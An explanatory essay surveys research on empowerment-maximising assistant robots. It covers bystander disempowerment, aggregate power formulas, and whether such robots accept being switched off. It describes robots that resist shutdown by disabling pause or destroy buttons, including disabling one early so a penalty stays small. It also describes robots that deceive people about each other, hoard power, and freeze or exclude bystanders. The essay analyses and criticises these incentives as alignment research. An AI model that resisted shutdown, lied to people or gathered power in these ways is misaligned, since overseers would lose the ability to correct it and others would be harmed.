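Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, measured how often helping one person reduces another's influence. They simulated a 5-by-5 grid with walls, movable boxes and three agents: a user, an assistant and a bystander. The user and the bystander each took the shortest path to their own goal, and each got a new random goal after reaching it. Neither could pass through a box. One version of the assistant learned to maximise the user's empowerment, and another learned to infer the user's goal and help them reach it. Neither version got a reward for helping the bystander.

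To measure a person's influence, the software tried each of their possible first steps equally often, let everyone move at random for two more steps, and calculated how much the person's final position revealed about their first step. This is a narrow form of empowerment. For someone with five possible moves on open floor, it is 0.71 bits, whereas the capacity over three steps is 4.64 bits, so the estimate largely misses a person's ability to carry out a plan. Yang and colleagues added up the estimates over each run of 50 steps and counted a bystander as disempowered if the total was lower than with an assistant that acted at random.

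They tested four kinds of assistant in 100 random layouts each. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost influence:

| What the assistant could do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

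The definition counts any loss, however small, so an assistant that affected the bystander by chance would score about 50%. Most of these figures are near 50%. They show that bystanders often lose influence, but they don't show that these assistants were generally worse for bystanders than a random one. The layouts also gave the user a lot to gain, because the program that generated them placed boxes around the user at the start and tried to keep the other boxes off the bystander's route.

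The two objectives differed significantly only when the assistant could move any box, and the gap was widest when it could also freeze the bystander. The goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander whenever they tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal.

They suggest that the empowerment assistant had less reason to freeze the bystander because its forecasts had the bystander moving at random. If so, this simplification protected the bystander. A more accurate forecast, in which a frozen bystander stays still, could reward freezing for the same reason that the robot at the doorway gains by shutting someone in. The comparison also makes the empowerment assistant look better than it should, since the random assistant sometimes froze the bystander too.

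Yang and colleagues examined some of the layouts where bystanders lost most. An assistant that could push boxes but not pull them ended up on the bystander's goal and stayed there for the rest of the run. In some training runs, another assistant arranged boxes to form a narrow gap and stood in it. In a third layout, the bystander started out trapped in a corner, and the assistant left them there because the user's goal never appeared in that corner. The assistant's reward did not favour hurting the bystander in any of these cases.

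A theorem also gives a condition under which a bystander must lose empowerment. Suppose that, compared with a random assistant, the assistant takes four more actions that help the user but each reduce the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.5 bits. The bystander then loses at least 2 bits, and if they gain at most 1.5 bits in all other ways, they are worse off overall. The theorem applies to any training method, but its conclusion follows almost directly from its assumption that the losses outweigh the gains.

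### Scoring both people

An obvious fix is for the assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 110 further layouts, in which people had to collect a key before entering their goal. An assistant that considered only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of them, far more than chance would explain. The assistant that maximised the sum raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest.

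When the assistant gave the user and the bystander equal weight, users reached their goals significantly less often across the 106 layouts than with an assistant that served only them, while bystanders reached theirs significantly more often. Yang and colleagues point out that an assistant that accepts this loss to the user might fit society's values better, depending on whose interests it is supposed to serve. They say there is no correct answer to check the weights against. The assistant also needs to know what every bystander can do, which becomes less realistic as the number of bystanders grows.

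The idea has been traced to *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (2020), but that paper used "joint empowerment" differently, for the capacity from everyone's combined actions to the next state of the world, as if the group were a single agent. Suppose a lamp lights only when exactly one of two people presses a button. Together they have 1 bit of influence over it. But if each presses half the time and neither can predict the other, neither has any influence alone. A robot that maximised the group's capacity would leave this lamp as it is, while one that maximised the sum of individual capacities would try to give each person their own lamp.

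### When every agent maximises its own empowerment

Shah and colleagues studied groups in which each agent usually acts in its own interest. Their method treats the other agents' actions as noise in each agent's channel. Suppose an agent's commands have three times the power of its sensor noise. Alone, it has an empowerment of ½ log₂(1 + 3) = 1 bit. If another agent's movements add noise with twice the power of the sensor noise, this falls to ½ log₂(1 + 3/3) = 0.5 bits. The software works out each agent's best use of its power in turn, holding the others fixed, and repeats until no agent can gain by changing.

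In one simulation, an elastic tendon linked the tips of two pendulums, each with its own motor. When one pendulum's motor was much stronger, that pendulum usually swung upright and stayed there, while the tendon held the weaker one back. When the motors were about equally strong, both pendulums could get upright together, though each generally had less empowerment than the stronger pendulum in an unequal pair. Shah and colleagues then had one pendulum maximise the other's empowerment instead of its own. The pendulum it helped could get upright even when its own motor was too weak to lift it alone.

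The other simulation modelled a flock of 125 agents moving at constant speed. By default, each agent turned to match its neighbours' heading, so the flock soon moved in one direction and individual empowerment fell. When each agent also steered to maximise its influence over its own heading, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions. Shah and colleagues contrast this with a 2019 model by Charlesworth and Turner, in which agents that kept the widest possible range of future views available stayed together and aligned. They attribute such differences partly to what the agents sense.

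They also had 99 agents serve a single leader. The leader's empowerment rose, and it moved against the rest of the flock, which aligned and gave up its own freedom of direction. These simulations involved no people, and a home differs from a flock. But the simulations do show that agents can reduce each other's influence without aiming to, and that the stronger party may gain most. If two residents each owned a robot that maximised only its owner's empowerment, the outcome might depend on who had bought the stronger robot.

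### Adding up people's power

A plain sum does not prevent this kind of dominance, because it gives the same score whether two people have 3 bits each or one has 6 and the other none. Heitzig and Potham propose a different total, built on individual power, their measure of how many goals a person could reach and how reliably:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ I)

The sum runs over all the people, I is each person's individual power, and ξ (xi) is a positive number that sets how strongly the objective penalises inequality. With ξ at 1, a person who can reliably reach eight goals has 3 bits of power and adds 1/8 to the sum, while a person who can reliably reach two has 1 bit and adds 1/2. The people with the least power therefore add the most, and the robot raises P by making the sum smaller.

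| First person | Second person | Plain sum | P with ξ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 3 bits | 6 | 2.00 |
| 4 bits | 2 bits | 6 | 1.68 |
| 5 bits | 1 bit | 6 | 0.91 |
| 6 bits | 0 bits | 6 | −0.02 |

The robot prefers the equal split, but it will still accept some losses to one person in return for gains to another. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* gives a rough sense of the trade-off at this setting. If someone with 20 options loses one, another person with 20 must gain at least two to make up for it, and a person with 40 must gain at least five.

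Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from axioms. Anonymity requires that it makes no difference who has how much power. Independence requires that people unaffected by a choice have no influence on how the robot ranks the outcomes. Together with some technical conditions, these axioms imply that the robot must apply the same function to each person's power and add up the results.

As with individual power, Heitzig and Potham require that discounting all capabilities equally does not change the ranking. This leaves three kinds of total: one that favours the powerful, a plain sum, and one that favours the weak. They also require that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one, without reversing their order, always counts as an improvement. Only the total that favours the weak satisfies this. It also satisfies their "disempowerment focus", the condition that adding an all-powerful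 person to the group should change nothing. The axioms fix the formula except for the value of ξ.

### A person's last bit

Someone with 1 bit of power can choose between two goals, and someone with 0 bits has no choice. Heitzig and Potham prove that, under their formula, gains to others cannot always make up for taking away a person's last choice. Suppose two people have 1 bit each and ξ is 1. The sum is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, so P is 0. If the robot takes one person's bit, that person now adds 1 to the sum. The other person adds a positive amount however powerful they become, so P is always below 0.

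The protection fails with three people. At 1 bit each, the sum is 1.5. If one person drops to 0 bits and the other two rise to 3 bits each, the sum falls to 1 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1.25, so the robot prefers this outcome. In general, the formula protects a person's last bit against gains to k others, who start with 1 bit each, if k is no more than 2^ξ − 1. This requires a ξ of at least 2 for a household of four and at least 10 for a town of 1,024 people.

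Heitzig and Potham connect this protection with the idea of minimal individual rights, though they admit that so much aversion to inequality may seem extreme. The protection also differs from a right in the usual sense. With ξ at 1, the robot would take one person's last bit to raise somebody else from 0 bits to 2, which a right would normally forbid.

### Who chooses the setting?

Changing ξ can change which option the robot chooses. Suppose the robot can either give two people 3 bits each, or give one 8 bits and the other 2. With ξ at 1, the equal split scores 2.00 and the unequal one 1.98, so the robot chooses the equal split. With ξ at 0.5, the scores are 0.50 and 0.83, so it chooses the unequal one.

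A very high value causes problems too. Setting ξ to 10 would protect each person's last bit in the town, but the robot would then cut one person from 5 bits to 2 to raise another from 1 bit to 1.1. There is no mathematical answer to which of these exchanges is fair. If the manufacturer or owner chooses the setting, it also applies to visitors and neighbours, who never agreed to it.

Whether the robot combines power across people first or over time first is another moral choice. Heitzig and Potham combine people's power at each moment and then combine the moments. Suppose one person has 5 bits and another has 1 bit every day. P is 0.91 each day, and it would be the same if they swapped places every morning. The formula therefore gives taking turns the same score as leaving one person permanently at the bottom. Heitzig and Potham describe an alternative that adds up each person's power over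 their lifetime first, which with suitable settings gives taking turns a better score. They chose the other order mainly for practical reasons, such as making the score easier to use in training.

Comparing people also requires comparable lists of goals. If one person's list contains more variations on the same goal than another's, the first person will seem to have more power, and the robot may take options away from them to even things out.

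### Who counts as a person?

Every person adds a positive amount to the sum, so adding anyone lowers P. With two people who have 3 bits of empowerment each, P is 2.00. Adding a third person with 3 bits lowers it to 1.42, although nobody has lost any empowerment. If the list of people can change, the robot has a reason to keep visitors out.

Removing someone has the opposite effect. When one person has 5 bits and another has 1, dropping the weaker one from the list raises P from 0.91 to 5. A robot that stopped counting people when they died would therefore score the weaker person's death as an improvement. If it kept the dead person on the list at 0 bits, P would fall to −0.04. Heitzig and Potham's model avoids the problem by using a fixed list of people, but a real robot must build its list from what its cameras detect. Training could then reward it for failing to notice the people with the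 least power.

Heitzig and Potham expect difficulties over who counts as human in very large settings, but some already arise in a family with a newborn baby. If a parent has 5 bits and the baby, who can do almost nothing deliberately, has 0, then a drop to 3 bits for the parent lowers P by only 0.13. P would fall by 2 if the robot considered the parent alone. Under soft maximisation, in a simple one-step choice with the other settings at 1, a robot that considered only the parent would be four times as likely to pick the better option for the parent as the worse one. If it also considered the baby, it would be only 9% more likely to do so. Excluding the baby would restore the parent's influence on the robot's choices, but the robot would then have no reason to protect the baby.

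### Should a robot redistribute influence?

When one person has 5 bits of empowerment and another has 1, the formula rewards the robot for moving a bit from the first to the second, regardless of whether the first person earned it, owns it or agrees to give it up. If the first person's empowerment comes from a car, the robot has a reason to lend the car to a neighbour without asking.

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their robot might redistribute power, but say it is unclear whether this is undesirable, since it would happen only when it increased total power. But calculating that total requires a judgement about how much equality is worth, and someone who rejects that judgement has no reason to accept the result. There is also a serious case for redistribution, because several ethical traditions support a duty to empower people who have little power, and a robot that always respected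 existing advantages would help to preserve them. A public body might reasonably want a robot in a care home to give more help to the residents who can do least for themselves. Letting a household robot decide what the neighbours may use is much harder to justify.

The formula does not always favour an equal division either. Suppose two people have no power without a device that gives its owner 3 bits of power, and the device comes in two parts that are useless separately. P is −1 if each person gets one part and −0.17 if one person gets both, so the robot gives both parts to one person. P is the same whichever person that is.

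The robot could also change people's power by what it tells them. Suppose two neighbours would each share their tools if they expected the other to do the same, but neither does. The robot could increase both people's power by falsely telling each that the other had agreed. Heitzig and Potham expect that their robot might create such false beliefs, and suggest penalising it when people's beliefs about each other differ from its own predictions. None of this behaviour has experimental support yet, because their only learning experiment had a single simulated person.

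As an alternative, Heitzig and Potham mention using total power as a limit. The robot would help its owner, but only through actions that it does not expect to reduce the total in the long run. It would have no duty to redistribute power, but it could still take power from one person if others gained enough to keep the total up. A stricter limit would check each person separately and forbid any action that left a bystander with less influence than they would have without the robot. That would rule out shutting someone in a room to clear a doorway. Taken literally, it would also stop the robot from carrying a tray down a corridor that somebody else might want to use, so the designer would have to decide how much influence a bystander may lose, and for how long.

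## Would such a robot accept being switched off?

When someone switches a robot off, its robot empowerment falls to zero, because no command it could send would change what it senses. A robot that maximises this measure therefore has the same reason to avoid being switched off by its owner as it has to avoid a disabling fall down the stairs.

The other two measures favour keeping a working off switch, because it gives the person one more thing to control. This can add up to 1 bit each to human and transfer empowerment. With weights of 0.5 for human, 0.3 for transfer and 0.2 for robot empowerment, the switch adds up to 0.8 to the robot's score. A seven-jointed arm that senses every joint has 11.09 bits of robot empowerment over a single step, which contributes 2.22 to its score after weighting. If the arm could disable its own switch, it would leave the switch working only while it put the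 chance of a press below about 36%, so it would disable the switch when somebody came to use it.

### When stopping is the wrong response

Salge and Polani warned against relying on an off switch alone, because stopping can do harm. A robot helping a patient down the stairs, for example, should not go limp just because a sensor has detected a person nearby.

This is a good argument against using an automatic stop for every danger, but a weaker one for letting a robot resist a person who wants it off. The person at the switch usually has information about the patient that a proximity sensor lacks. It would be reasonable for the robot to lower the patient onto a step before shutting down. But a robot that is allowed to delay must judge when a delay is justified, using the same forward model that may have gone wrong. Much of the value of an off switch is that it works even when that model is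 mistaken.

Salge and Polani argue that a robot serves people by preserving itself. This holds when the robot is keeping its battery charged or avoiding a fall down the stairs, but not when its owner wants it off because it is faulty or just too loud.

### Why many goals favour staying on

The worry about shutdown also applies to objectives other than empowerment. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved that for most goals an agent could have, the best plan keeps options open. They worked with Markov decision processes, which model an agent moving from state to state. Each action has fixed probabilities for where it leads, and each state has a reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible.

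A small example shows the idea behind the proof. Suppose a robot on open floor can either shut down for good or walk to any of 13 cells and stay there. It maximises its average reward over an unlimited time, so only its final state matters. If 14 different rewards are assigned to the 14 possible final states in every possible order, shutdown gets the highest reward in one of every 14 assignments. Staying on is optimal in the other 13, or 93% of them, because it leads to more states, and the robot needs no survival instinct to prefer it.

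This argument works because the final states are interchangeable from the robot's current state, and the theorems require this kind of symmetry. Turner and colleagues show that such symmetries exist in many, but not all, environments where an agent can be shut down or destroyed.

The result also has limits for real robots. "Most" refers to a count of all possible reward functions, but engineers don't pick rewards at random, and an engineer who gives shutdown the highest reward gets a robot that shuts down. The original theorems also concern optimal policies, whereas real robots use learned policies that are far from optimal. A chapter of Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies.

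When the objective is robot empowerment, the robot's preference for staying on does not depend on how rewards are assigned, because its empowerment is 0 bits when it is shut down and 3.70 bits on the open floor. The theorems describe this preference as a tendency across many possible objectives, but here it is built into the objective.

### Keeping only human empowerment

Even if the objective drops robot empowerment and scores only what people can do, a useful robot still has a reason to stay on, because being on raises human empowerment. In Salge and Polani's long-horizon conjecture, the robot protects itself for people's sake, but such a robot may also resist people who try to switch it off.

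A robot that maximises a person's channel capacity at a single moment gains nothing by disabling its off switch. The switch is one more option, which the person is free not to use, so disabling it can only lower their empowerment or leave it unchanged. The problem arises when the robot forecasts what the person will do, as it did with the child and the stairs. If it expects them to press the switch and then manage without its help, it counts the loss of that help as a loss of empowerment.

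Heitzig and Potham analysed this situation with their own measure, individual power, in a model with one person and one robot. The robot has a pause button, which the person can press again to restart it, and a destroy button, which is permanent. While it is running, the robot can enable both buttons, only the pause button, or neither. The model has these parameters:

- y is the number of goals the person can reach with the robot's help
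- x is the smaller number they can reach while the robot is paused or after it is destroyed
- p is the probability, at each step, that the person pauses the robot or leaves it paused
- q is the probability, at each step, that they destroy it if the button works
- γ is the robot's discount on the future

Pausing and destroying the robot also count as goals the person might have, so each working button adds one to the number of goals the person can reach. In the main example, where y is 100, x is 90 and γ is 0.99, the robot enables the pause button if p is below about 1/11, and disables the destroy button unless q is negligible.

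In the first result, a person with a working pause button can reach 101 goals while the robot runs and 91 while it is paused, an average of 101 − 10p. This is more than 100 if p is below 10%. The actual limit is slightly lower because the objective gives extra weight to the times when the person has least power. Destruction leaves the person with 10 fewer goals at every later step, so the robot tolerates a much lower risk of being destroyed.

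The same equations show how the limits change with the robot's usefulness. In this table y is 100, the settings for aversion to inequality are 1, and the last column assumes that the person hardly ever pauses the robot:

| Goals within reach without the robot | Pause button stays on if p is below | Destroy button stays on if q is below |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | any value | 1 in 200 |
| 90 | 9.2% | 1 in 1,200 |
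| 50 | 1.0% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1 in 92,000 |

The more a person relies on the robot, the less it will accept being paused. A robot that lets someone reach ten times as many goals as they could alone would disable its pause button if it expected the person to press it more than about once in 800 steps.

Heitzig and Potham state their result more favourably: the robot will allow pausing unless p, q or the difference between y and x is too large. They derive this from equations for some parameter ranges and from a numerical simulation for the rest, so it is a result about this model and not a general theorem about such robots. The paper is also inconsistent about units, introducing x and y as bits of power but using them as numbers of goals in the proof's formulas. If they were bits, a robot that added 3 bits to a person's power would accept being paused up to 14% of the time, and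 one that added 10 bits only 0.1%.

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* gives a more reassuring result from an earlier version of the model. With p and q both at 1% and y at 100, the robot would disable both buttons only if the person could reach no more than about one goal without it. But the formula for that threshold leaves out the chance that the person destroys the robot while it is running. Including that chance, as the 2026 equations do, raises the threshold to about 49 goals, so the robot would disable both buttons even for some people who could reach dozens of goals without it.

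The robot also has a rather weak reason to accept a pause. It leaves the button on only because pausing is on the list of things a person might want. If the designer left pausing off the list, the button would add nothing to the score and the robot would always disable it. The model doesn't represent the possibility that the person has noticed a fault, even though people are most likely to reach for a pause button when something is going wrong. It assumes the robot is useful, and a rise in p is simply a reason for the robot to disable the button.

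An alternative is to design the agent from the start to accept correction, a property that researchers call corrigibility. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes such an agent, shows in simulation that it is corrigible in several toy universes, and proves the same for a broader range of universes that satisfy certain constraints. An engineer would have to check whether a kitchen satisfies them, but the agent's corrigibility does not depend on the designer having listed shutdown among a person's possible goals. Heitzig and Potham hoped that corrigibility would follow from a single objective, but their own model suggests that it does not do so reliably.

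### A robot with more power than its owner

Heitzig and Potham expect two further side effects. They present both as hypotheses without formal analysis, though they work through an example of each in their 2025 paper.

First, the robot may gain more power than the person it is helping. Suppose it can open a series of boxes, each containing ten switches that control different parts of the world. Four switches in each box have labels a person can read, and the other six have labels only the robot can read. The robot hands over the four readable ones because they add to the person's power. It keeps the other six because the person couldn't use them and handing them over would delay the next box. After five boxes, the person has 20 switches and the robot has 30.

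The robot wasn't trying to collect switches, and in this version it doesn't use them. In a second version, the next box becomes available only after someone flips all the switches left over from the previous box. The robot then flips them, changing parts of the world without knowing what the person wants there. A research assistant could end up in the same position if it made discoveries that only it could understand.

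Heitzig and Potham say it is debatable whether this is a problem, since the person's power rises too. That is fair as long as the robot works as intended. But a faulty robot with 30 switches can do more damage than a faulty robot with none, and is harder for its owner to stop. The objective accounts for this only if the robot's world model includes the chance of such a fault.

### Useful lies

The second side effect is that the robot may mislead people about each other. In the 2025 example, two people each choose whether to cooperate, and each has one goal. These are their chances of reaching it:

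| Choices | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 75% | 75% |
| Only the first cooperates | 33% | 100% |
| Only the second cooperates | 100% | 33% |
| Neither cooperates | 17% | 17% |

If each person correctly predicts the other, one cooperates and the other takes advantage. The robot can do better by telling each of them that the other will refuse to cooperate. Each then expects a 33% chance from cooperating and 17% from refusing, so both cooperate and each ends up with a 75% chance. With the reliability setting ζ at 2 and the inequality setting ξ at 1, lying raises the total power P by about 1.5 bits, from −3.32 to −1.83.

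These numbers follow from the formula, so the incentive exists at least in this game. Any estimate of how often it would arise in ordinary life is conjecture. The 2025 paper suggests that the better total might justify the deception, but the example has only one round. If the two people met again, each would remember that the other had cooperated after all, and they would have less reason to believe what the robot told them next, including whether it was safe to leave switched on.

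### What the safeguards leave open

Heitzig and Potham recommend soft maximisation as a precaution against a flawed score, but it also weakens the good behaviour, because the proof of the pause-button result assumes a robot that always takes the top-scoring action. In the example with 100 and 90 goals, with p at 5% and q at 1%, enabling only the pause button scores highest, but it beats disabling both buttons by less than 0.01 bits. If the robot made this choice once and for all, with βᵣ (the number that sets how strongly it favours high scores) at 5, as in the key-fetching experiment, it would enable only the pause button 36% of the time, both buttons 28% of the time, and neither 36% of the time, leaving the owner unable to pause it.

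A robot that sometimes picks bad actions should expect to do so later. If a growing share of the switches in each successive box could destroy the world, the robot would eventually stop opening boxes because it might press one of those switches by mistake. A lower βᵣ makes it stop earlier but also makes it more likely to open another box by accident. The 2025 paper therefore suggests using a low value for planning and a higher one for acting, so that the robot prepares for more mistakes than it makes, but neither paper tests this.

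Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the robot for misleading people about each other, which would also give it a reason to share its predictions. The penalty has to outweigh whatever the robot gains by lying, which varies from case to case. The robot also needs an accurate model of what people believe. The penalty covers only beliefs about other people, so a robot could still exaggerate its own usefulness to discourage its owner from switching it off.

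A third safeguard is to make the robot plan as if it might fail. At each step, its world model would include a chance greater than 1 − γ that it stops working, which is more than 1% if γ is 0.99. A robot that expects to break down should avoid making people dependent on it. Heitzig and Potham also describe a version in which the robot assumes it might become corrupted and start to minimise people's power.

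The second version could change the result about the destroy button, although neither paper repeats the calculation. Suppose a person can reach 100 goals with a healthy robot, 90 with a destroyed one and only 1 with a corrupted one. The chance of corruption is 1 in 1,000, and the person would always destroy a corrupted robot if they could. Under the same formula as before, applied to a single period, the robot should leave the destroy button on even if the person would destroy a healthy robot 89% of the time. Only this proposal gives the robot a proper reason to accept an off switch, which is that it might itself have gone wrong.

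Whether the robot accepts being switched off still depends on a designer choosing its estimate of the chance that it will become corrupted, and on the robot keeping that estimate. A corrupted robot would disable the off button if it could, so an uncorrupted one would have to make sure in advance that it couldn't do so later.

The last approach limits the robot's own power directly. Attainable utility preservation, introduced in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), gives the robot a main task and a set of unrelated auxiliary goals. The robot loses points whenever an action changes how well it could pursue those other goals. The reasoning is similar to the case for empowerment: if the designer has specified the wrong task, a robot that preserves its ability to do many things has probably preserved its ability to do the right one. But the robot aims to keep this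 ability where it is, whereas an empowerment-maximising robot tries to increase it. In a common form, the score is

score = R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, a₀)

R is the reward for the main task, and Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the robot could do on auxiliary goal i after taking action a in state s. The baseline action a₀ is usually to do nothing, and λ (lambda) sets how cautious the robot is.

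Suppose the robot could score 5, 5 and 10 on three auxiliary goals if it did nothing, and 8, 9 and 13 if it took a master key. The changes add up to 10, half the baseline total of 20, so the penalty for taking the key is 0.5λ. If the key is worth 0.2 to the main task, the robot takes it when λ is 0.1, since the penalty is 0.05, and leaves it when λ is 1, since the penalty is 0.5.

The penalty counts gains as well as losses, as *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) explains, so it is useful against a robot that collects power. It can also protect an off switch. If someone is about to switch the robot off, blocking the switch would leave it able to pursue far more goals than doing nothing would, so the penalty is large. But this works only if the forecast of what happens when the robot does nothing includes the person pressing the switch. If the robot disables the switch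 a week earlier, when nobody is near, a short-range forecast shows little difference between disabling it and doing nothing, so the penalty is small.

Heitzig and Potham point out that the method measures what the robot can do instead of what people can do. A robot might therefore refuse to pick up a key that would let its owner out of a locked room, because holding the key would increase its own options. The designer has to set λ high enough to keep the robot from grabbing power and low enough to let it help in ordinary ways.

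*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* proposes adjusting λ while the system runs, using a statistical method that guarantees a limit on how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run. This suits mistakes that a robot can make many times, such as bumping into furniture. A limit on the average rate offers much less protection against a robot disabling its off switch, since it only has to do that once.
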